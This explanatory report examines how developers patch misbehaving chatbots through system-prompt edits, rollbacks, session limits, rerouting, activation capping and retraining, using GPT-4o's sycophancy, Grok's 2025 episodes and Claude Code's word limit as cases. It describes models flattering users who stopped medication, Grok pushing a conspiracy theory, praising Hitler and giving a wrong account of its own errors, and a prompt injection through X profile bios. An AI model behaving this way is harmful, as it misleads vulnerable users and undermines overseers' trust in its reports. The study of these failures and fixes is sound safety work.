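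## Changing the system prompt

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to the model's training, but it changed the system prompt first. It made that change late on Sunday, April 27, 2025, to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", and began restoring the earlier model the next day.

A developer can edit the system prompt before finding out why the model is misbehaving, because the edit requires only a description of the behavior the developer wants. Retraining requires working out which examples or rewards to change, and rolling back requires an older version without the fault.

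80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video about Grok's troubles in 2025, describes how a developer can respond when it dislikes a model's answers. The developer can look for different pretraining data, collect better example answers or change what it rewards, but all of these take far more time and money than editing the system prompt. The presenter calls a prompt edit "the shallowest possible fix" because it doesn't change the model itself.

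### How an instruction acts on unchanged weights

To write a reply, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the system prompt s, the conversation so far c, and the weights w:

P(next token | s, c, w)

Unlike retraining, editing the system prompt s leaves the model's weights w unchanged and changes only the input they process. The edit takes effect with the first request that includes the new text, but the old behavior returns as soon as someone deletes the instruction.

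A short instruction can have a large effect because post-training has taught the model to follow text in the system role. If training has also taught the model a bad habit, the instruction has to counteract it. In a hypothetical example, an instruction against flattery divides the odds of a flattering reply by ten. A model that flatters in 20% of its replies has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The instruction cuts the odds to 0.025, so the model flatters in 2.4% of replies. A model that flatters in 90% of its replies has odds of 9. The same instruction cuts them to 0.9, so the model still flatters in 47% of replies.

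Real instructions are less consistent than this, and one that works well on one question may do almost nothing on another. But the arithmetic shows why an instruction that nearly removes a mild habit can leave a strong one easy to notice.

### OpenAI's patches for flattery and goblins

GPT-4o's old prompt instructed the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", match the user's vibe, and show "genuine curiosity". The replacement, which Willison set beside the old text, begins "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user." It instructs the model to be direct, forbids "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and ends by calling for professionalism and "grounded honesty".

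OpenAI had made two changes at once, deleting the request to mirror the user and adding a ban on flattery. It later said that the old wording had not caused the fault, so most of the patch's effect probably came from the added lines. These countered a tendency in the weights without removing it. OpenAI described the patch as a temporary workaround while it restored the earlier model, and it has not published any measurement of how much flattery the patch removed. Users had the patched model for only a day or two, which was too short to show whether the instruction would have kept working in long conversations.

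The new text also specified what the model should do instead of flattering users. If it had only banned flattery, a model that has learned to please might have complied by becoming cold.

The goblin patch had to last longer, because GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and every recent version had the habit. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they added an instruction to Codex's prompt. OpenAI publishes that prompt, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that it bans talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The list matches the tics that OpenAI's investigation had identified.

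Such a list covers only the symptoms someone has already noticed. If the training favored whimsical creatures in general, the model could replace goblins with a creature not on the list. The instruction also applies only to Codex, not to products that other companies build on GPT-5.5.

### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok has a long public record of prompt edits that fixed problems or caused them. Elon Musk owns both its developer, xAI, and the social network X. People can talk to Grok privately or tag its account, @grok, in a post on X. The account replies publicly and has its own prompt.

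In February 2025, around the launch of Grok 3, users shared screenshots in which Grok wrote that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to 80,000 Hours, the patch was a request in the system prompt, but with a little prodding, users still got Grok to suggest that Trump should die.

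Users soon found another new line in the prompt, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued the system was working as it should, since xAI let users read the prompt.

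Outsiders quickly caught the edit to Grok's system prompt, but a single employee had been able to change Grok's public answers about the company's owner without needing a colleague's approval.

Deleting the line may not have brought back the old answers. When Fortune asked Grok about the subject, it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation" but was "not the top dog". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers stayed softer after the reversal. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or another hidden control. A routine model update or different search results could have had the same effect, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

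A worse episode followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone changed the prompt of the @grok account. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary history.

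When users objected, Grok would apologize and then immediately bring up South Africa again. Unlike a one-off mistake, a faulty prompt keeps affecting responses because the service sends it with every request. The user's objection is only one message in the conversation, and the model has learned to give user messages less authority than the system prompt.

On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Grok's description of its temporary prompt included a general instruction to be skeptical of mainstream narratives, which could explain this. But a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, and The Decoder notes that xAI did not clarify whether the two faults were connected.

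xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had caused Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made it had got around the company's existing review process, and xAI did not name the person. It restored the earlier prompt and promised to do three things:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change
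- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review
- set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed

### The sixteen hours of July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok had its most notorious failure. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and xAI changed Grok's instructions. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that xAI uploaded a prompt to GitHub on July 6 instructing Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) reports that the prompt also described subjective viewpoints from the media as biased.

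At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code that feeds the @grok account. The update accidentally added instructions that the company had stopped using, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The next day Grok praised Hitler, sneered at a Jewish surname and called itself "MechaHitler". It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

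xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May, which should have shortened this incident. 80,000 Hours found that users in Poland were getting abusive replies from Grok while it was still night in California. xAI says it noticed the problem in the morning.

xAI then changed more than the prompt. It said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it, and it deleted the line about politically incorrect claims the same night. When it apologized on July 11, it blamed three of the old instructions: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts from earlier in the same thread. It removed the code responsible, reworked the system around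 it and published the new prompt.

Grok's instruction about tone resembles GPT-4o's old instruction to match the user's vibe, which OpenAI concluded did not cause that model's flattery. Both companies may be right, because the effect of such an instruction depends on whose tone the model is matching. ChatGPT usually answers one person in private, while Grok was answering public threads in which people competed to get the vilest reply.

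xAI did have a procedure for testing prompts. A longer version of its statement appears in an anonymous repost, *Groks instructies*, and describes tests of the @grok prompt against the range of personas found on X. But if the old instructions arrived later, through a change to other code, a test of the official prompt could not have found them.

### Doubts about xAI's explanation

Several observers doubted that a prompt alone could have had this effect. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, thought a change in training more likely. He told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that relying on one line of the prompt to hold back Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have had anything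 like this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and took further training as his baseline explanation. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thought that a badly phrased prompt and new training data had probably both contributed.

Messing and Mowshowitz responded before xAI gave its full explanation, and they were judging the line that was public on GitHub. xAI later blamed other, more provocative lines, so their doubts count less against its final explanation than against the theory popular in the first two days.

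Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. This does not contradict xAI's final explanation, which was that the old instructions had come in through other code. But it means that people who relied on the published prompts could not have known what instructions Grok was receiving.

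There is also some evidence for xAI's version. Grok's replies turned abusive overnight, which fits a change to its instructions late on July 7. Mowshowitz also notes that, by all reports, only the public account went wrong, not private Grok. If both used the same weights, training alone cannot explain the difference. However, 80,000 Hours found decent evidence that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model behind @grok the weekend before, so the weights may have differed.

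Grok's own explanation does not match what xAI later reported. According to PolitiFact, while Grok was still posting, it called its earlier statements an error "from an earlier model iteration".

Most likely, the instructions encouraged provocative responses and the model's weights did little to prevent them. xAI could test this by running each of the two models with both the old and new instructions, but it has reported only ablations of the prompt.

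### Surnames and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the shutdown, and users found two new faults within days. When they asked for its surname, the model, which has none, searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had removed the instructions behind that episode, but the web was now full of reports about it, and Grok took them as information about itself.

When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a contested subject, it often looked up Musk's opinion first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

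The prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to agree with them. By July 13 xAI had written into the prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI was treating the prompt change as a stopgap, much as OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

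Two days later xAI announced more edits, which Willison (2025) found on GitHub. In one line, xAI told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, it told Grok that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, and to avoid searching the web or X for them. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because users could still trigger the search by requesting it.

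Because the ban on searching covers questions about Grok's behavior, it directs the model away from the news reports that would tell a user what Grok did on July 8.

### How far the edits moved Grok

A few hours after xAI turned the public account back on, Musk announced that the company was giving up on fixing the MechaHitler fault with a better system prompt, according to 80,000 Hours' paraphrase. xAI had tried for several hours and found it too hard to do without producing the "woke" chatbot that Musk also wanted to avoid.

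Mowshowitz quotes a similar view from Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, who wrote that "it is hard to prompt your way out of deeply ingrained tics", including writing style, overall worldview and taboos. Roon thought that trying to do so turns the model into a bundle of contradictions. This fits the experiment Lambert described, in which personas set by a prompt broke far more easily than trained ones.

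The New York Times measured the effect of the edits. Its reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. They ran the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. If the API served the same weights each time, any consistent difference between the sets of answers came from the prompt.

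By July 11 the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The edits had moved its answers to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

Some individual answers changed completely. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". The newspaper also tried a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

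The prompt was therefore a powerful but imprecise control. An instruction to be politically incorrect, or to distrust the mainstream media, doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model has to derive one from its training, and the result may be the opposite of what the instruction's writer intended. The reporters tested the model through the API, whereas the @grok account reads posts on X and searches the web, so its public answers may have shifted more or less than the API answers.

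A developer can more easily change a single answer it dislikes. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), which does not say how xAI made the change.

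### Grok's troubles in 2026

Around the turn of 2026, users got Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that Grok had posted millions of sexualized images on X within days. Masnick and Bode, who write the blog Techdirt, recall that Musk at first joined in by having Grok put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini. As criticism grew, he warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". Some of the people affected have sued the company.

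xAI had blamed the "white genocide" and "MechaHitler" episodes on a few lines of text. This time Musk put the responsibility on the users. That was partly fair, since people had asked for the images and the police have arrested some of them. But a model that makes such images on request also has a fault of its own, and punishing users does not repair it.

The most recent episode involved instructions that the company had not written. In August 2026 xAI, by then SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6, and Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, thought the company was trying to repair Grok's reputation. Within days Grok was posting false accusations against Musk and calling for an assassination. Grok's explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, 2026). Users had exploited the biographies on their X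 profiles, as IBTimes UK had reported three days earlier.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read for another purpose, such as a web page or a profile. It works for the same reason a system prompt does. The model processes all the text together, and only training teaches it to obey some parts and treat the rest as information. A service that feeds strangers' writing to its model therefore gives them some of the developer's influence over the model's character. Mowshowitz warned in July 2025 that posts addressed to Grok could contain invisible instructions.

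### Control over the prompt

A system prompt change made to repair a model is technically indistinguishable from an abusive one. Grok's instructions to ignore criticism of Musk and to stop imitating him were both short texts that xAI's servers sent along with users' questions. Anyone who can edit that text can change what Grok tells all its users within minutes, without retraining anything.

Each safeguard xAI adopted in 2025 had a gap. In February, users spotted the offending line because they could read the prompt. In May, someone got around the review process. In July, the published prompts did not include the text that xAI blamed. Willison found that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service.

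Even a complete and current copy of the system prompt would show only one of the ways to change a chatbot's answers. The Decoder's reporting raised the possibility of other controls, such as further training, and Babuschkin replied "Good point" to the call for openness about those too. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta notes that May was the second time xAI had blamed an unapproved edit, and she wants audit trails for a chatbot's outputs. An investigator could then check what led to a particular answer without having to trust the company's account.

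Reviews help against a rogue employee, but they do not restrain an owner who approves of the edit. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on July 8, and a version of it was back within a week. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*, the revised prompt required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for such statements. As far as anyone knows, the revision was company policy and broke no rule. Publishing the prompt at least let readers see the policy and The New York Times test its effects. Willison wished that OpenAI would publish its prompts too, as Anthropic does.

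### Side effects of a patch

A prompt change can do harm even when it is honest and carefully tested. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, and Anthropic tried to correct this through training, product changes and the system prompt. In April 2026 it added a line to Claude Code's prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

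Anthropic tested the new prompt for several weeks before release, and none of its evaluations showed a loss of coding quality. Four days after release, it withdrew the line because coding quality had fallen.

Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Everything a model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so the length limit may have cut useful reasoning along with the padding. A trait that annoys users can also be useful, and a developer that suppresses it with one blunt sentence in the prompt may discover this only afterwards.

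Patches also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to carry over every instruction from older prompts, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track, and with GPT-5.5 the same detail can add noise or lead to "overly mechanical answers". Willison reported in 2026 that Claude Code's prompt had recently shrunk by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work. OpenAI's ban on goblins and pigeons is such a list. Once a later model no longer has the habit, the ban will still carry that risk but have no benefit. Nobody will complain about it, so it could easily stay in the prompt for years.

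After its own mistake, Anthropic tightened its rules for Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, separately for each model, and continues to test the effect of individual lines by removing them. Instructions written for one model should go only to that model. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic will also try it for a while before releasing it gradually. Anthropic would probably have caught the word limit under these rules. But developers change the prompt first because it is fast, and they would lose that speed if they applied all these rules in an emergency. OpenAI could hardly have waited weeks to stop GPT-4o from congratulating people for giving up their medication.

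## Rolling back, restricting or suspending the model

OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt on April 27, 2025 to tone down the model's flattery, but the weights that produced it stayed in use. Over the next two days, OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to the previous version of GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested at the time that a prompt alone could not easily reverse flattery once training had put it into the weights.

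A developer can begin a rollback before it understands the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI decided on Sunday to go back to the older version, and that its teams met on Monday to find out what had gone wrong with the new one.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to roll out the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users |
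| Saturday and Sunday | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins the rollback |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users are back on the older version by the afternoon, and everyone is by late that day |

Sam Altman almost immediately admitted that the new version "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people) and promised a fix, The Decoder reported on April 26.

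The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI rolled back the update for free users first and did not explain why. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today". Fortune dates the post to Tuesday afternoon, and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

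OpenAI has not published exact times, but the dates allow a rough calculation. Suppose the update reached its last users at noon on Friday, the patch went out at 11 p.m. on Sunday, and the rollback ended at 11 p.m. on Tuesday. The faulty version would then have been fully live for 59 hours before the patch and 107 hours (about four and a half days) before the rollback ended. Either figure could be wrong by half a day.

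ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If each had used it just once, at a random time in the week, about 176 million would have used the unpatched version (59 of the week's 168 hours) and about 318 million would have used the faulty weights with or without the patch (107 hours). Many people use ChatGPT more than once a week, which would raise these numbers. Some paying users choose other models, and free users got the old version back earlier, which would lower them. The fault lasted less than a week but probably reached hundreds of millions of people.

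### What a rollback requires

To roll back a model, the developer needs a saved copy of the older weights and a record of the settings used with them. The weights are usually easy to keep because they are files. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of its levels and accidentally reduced it at a third. It restored the third level on February 4, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

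The older version also needs computers to run on. The faulty GPT-4o and its predecessor were versions of the same model, so the same machines could presumably run either. Going back to a different model may be harder. OpenAI retires little-used models from ChatGPT to serve its newer ones better. The models it retired in 2026 included GPT-4.5, which it had introduced as its largest model.

Prompts and tools have to suit the restored version too. According to *Backward compatibility*, a copy of OpenAI's guidance for developers, the same messages can work differently on two snapshots of one model. An emergency instruction written to restrain a flattering version might make its predecessor curt, so the developer has to decide whether to keep it after the rollback. Tools can cause similar trouble. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it also withdrew canvas, a panel for editing documents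 and code, from that model. To restore the earlier version, OpenAI would have had to bring canvas back or make sure the model could work without it.

It is often harder to show that the older version was better. The March version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. Restoring a version from before the January 2025 update would also have removed seven months of knowledge, because that update had moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024.

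When OpenAI kept GG, it compromised between usefulness and character without telling users. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The newspaper did not sort the cases by version, so they can't be used to measure how much harm GG did.

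OpenAI had more direct evidence when it rolled back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in June 2025. It had released the version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, and its automated monitoring then detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not say what kind of content had been flagged.

### What a rollback leaves behind

The faulty GPT-4o praised people who had stopped taking their medication and reassured users who said they had harmed animals, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. A rollback doesn't help someone who has already acted on such a reply. The developer would have to find the conversation and contact the user.

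The old replies can also influence the restored model, because ChatGPT lets users continue a conversation after the model behind it has changed. If a user returned to a conversation from that weekend, the restored GPT-4o's context would have included the earlier flattering replies.

Stored memories are a similar problem. The April update had changed the conditions under which GPT-4o saved memories, and in its accounts of the rollback, OpenAI does not mention deleting any that the faulty version had saved. A note that a user had made a historic discovery could therefore have remained after the rollback.

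The faulty version can also influence later models, because OpenAI reuses answers and user ratings in training. If a developer does not exclude the faulty version's answers and their ratings, users' approval of flattery may help train the next model. The developer can exclude them only if it has recorded which version wrote each answer.

### Business customers on fixed versions

A rollback of ChatGPT does not necessarily change what OpenAI's business customers get. When the April update came out, Neowin (2025) reported that it was available in ChatGPT but not yet through the API. If so, customers who used the name chatgpt-4o-latest would have stayed on the March version throughout. However, The Decoder wrote that the name still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, in which case they may have received the faulty version too.

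Neither the update nor the rollback affected customers on a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but says it plans to keep serving this snapshot, and one from August 2024, to business customers until January 14, 2027.

Keeping a model version unchanged can also preserve a fault for a long time. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, which already had the goblin habit, from ChatGPT in March 2026, but business customers can use it until April 2027.

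OpenAI could replace the weights behind a fixed version of a model, but customers pay for that version to stay the same. It could also retire the version. It normally gives at least six months' notice for a generally available model and three for a specialized one, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". That exception would surely cover a model that encouraged people to give up medication, but probably not one that mentioned goblins.

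OpenAI also advises customers to compare the old and new models on typical requests before switching. This is sensible because a replacement may have new faults, but it delays the correction further.

Some customers have trained copies of a snapshot on their own data. These copies keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, and they may share its behavior. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers cannot start new training through OpenAI's self-serve platform, so they cannot repeat their training there on a corrected model.

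### Suspending the service and limiting conversations

If no earlier version is sound, a developer can suspend the service, as Microsoft did with Tay and xAI did with Grok's text replies. Suspension stops new harm whatever the cause, but it takes the model away from people who were using it without trouble. It is easier to justify when the fault affects one feature that the developer can switch off separately.

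In February 2023 Microsoft restricted its Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day for each user, where a turn is one question and one reply. According to *Bing Unbound*, the chatbot had told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy. Microsoft had found that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" (*The new Bing & Edge*). After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the conversation.

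The session limit allowed at most four earlier exchanges to influence a reply, and it did not change the model's weights.

Microsoft expected the limit to inconvenience few people, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But those figures came from people using a search engine, and many users wanted longer chats back. Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day.

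A limit like this helps only with faults that develop during a conversation. It would have stopped GPT-4o from telling a user, after an hour of chat, that he was a divine messenger, but it would not have prevented flattery in the model's first reply.

Long conversations were still a problem in 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards could "degrade" in them. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which are much less intrusive than Bing's limit but rely on users to follow them.

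### Sending sensitive messages to another model

A developer can also keep a flawed model in service but have a different model answer the messages it handles badly. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that the company would soon do this for some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected acute distress. A reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking would answer, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that its reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

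OpenAI was testing the system by late September, and users noticed. Many were attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had brought back in August after removing it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model for each message and that any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

The Decoder pointed out that Turley described a wider system than OpenAI had announced. The September plan gave acute distress as its example, but Turley spoke of sensitive and emotional topics in general. The switch was also hard to notice unless the user knew to ask about it.

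A router will inevitably switch some users unnecessarily, because acute distress is rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Suppose a router detects 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly reroute 63 people and wrongly reroute about 1,000. A false alarm does little harm if the second model is good, but someone who likes the first model's character will notice the change of tone mid-conversation.

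Rerouting also gave OpenAI time to retrain. On October 3 it updated GPT-5 Instant and reported that the model now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI then began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which could reply faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

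This repair requires another model that doesn't have the fault. OpenAI could use it for conversations with users in distress because its reasoning models handled them better, but it would not have helped with a habit that all of OpenAI's recent models shared.

### Holding a model to its usual character

Microsoft limited every Bing conversation because it had no way to intervene only in those that were going wrong. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that might make such selective intervention possible. It measures how far a model has drifted from its usual character and pushes it back only when the drift is too large.

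The measurement uses activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a token. Each list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. If a model's activations differ consistently between two kinds of behavior, subtracting the average activations for one from those for the other gives a direction in that space.

Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates a model's normal assistant character from the other characters it can play. They used three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model they followed these steps:

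1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost.
2. They asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. Another model judged whether each answer was fully in character.
4. They averaged the activations over the answers for each role.
5. They averaged the activations for another 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself.
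6. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for the model as itself.

The result is the assistant axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie toward one end, near the model's normal character, and roles such as ghost and bard lie toward the other. Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the normal answers. This direction was similar to the assistant axis in all three models.

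To check that the axis influences behavior, the researchers steered the models along it. When they pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When they pushed models toward the assistant end, the models were less likely to comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

They then tracked the models through conversations with simulated users. The models stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Drift did not always lead to harm, since a model playing an angel can be as far from its normal character as one playing a demon. But models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

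Constant steering toward the assistant end could make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum, the update is:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The product h·v gives the model's position on the axis. Suppose the minimum is 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the update adds 2 units of v and raises the position to 5. The rest of the activations stay the same.

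Lu and colleagues tried different minimums and groups of layers on Qwen and Llama. They got the best results by setting the minimum at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded and capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful replies to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Even after a 60% reduction, a jailbreak that worked 70% of the time would still work 28% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose their settings by comparing these same scores, so the results might be weaker on new prompts.

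They also replayed several troubling conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user came to believe he was awakening an AI's consciousness and mentioned his family was worried. Uncapped Qwen told him, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped version was more measured and did not encourage the delusion.

*ContextEcho* (2026) later tested steering along the same axis in Qwen after long coding sessions had changed the model's character. Stronger steering moved the activations back toward their normal position, but the model's visible behavior did not recover. The experiment steered at only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that capping needed several, so the result does not rule out their method. It does mean that developers have to check the model's replies as well as the position of its activations on the axis.

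*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that the damage steering does to a model's other abilities depends on which layer is steered and how strongly. Capping should carry less of this risk because, at least in English, it leaves most replies unchanged.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the measurement on Qwen in 31 languages. They compared each language's axis with the English one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Spanish scored 0.911 and Swahili 0.378. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal character lay below the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set for English. An English cap would therefore alter ordinary conversations in all of these languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test whether this would make the answers worse,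 but they suggest that developers may need to set a separate minimum for each language.

Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models or the most capable models, and they consider using capping in a real product an open problem. Even if capping works in products, it can only return a model to its normal character. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was part of its normal character, so a cap set from that version's own answers would have preserved the flattery.

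## Retraining the character

Activation capping can return a model to its normal character but can't improve that character. To improve it, the developer has to train the model further. The developer can change what the training rewards, remove bad examples from the data, add better ones, or train the model in situations that bring out the fault.

### Changing what training rewards

When a reward signal has caused the fault, the developer can remove the signal or reduce its weight. This prevents further reinforcement but doesn't undo what the model has already learned, so the developer also has to train the habit away or start again from a version saved before the signal took effect. The training data may need cleaning too. If OpenAI had only removed the reward that favored mentions of goblins, answers containing them that were reused as training data could have kept reinforcing the habit.

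Removing one signal may not be enough, because a reward can strengthen a trait that it doesn't measure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, the equation is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait across the model's answers, and ΔT is its change in one training step. The score s measures how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance of s and ω is positive when training favors answers that show more of the trait.

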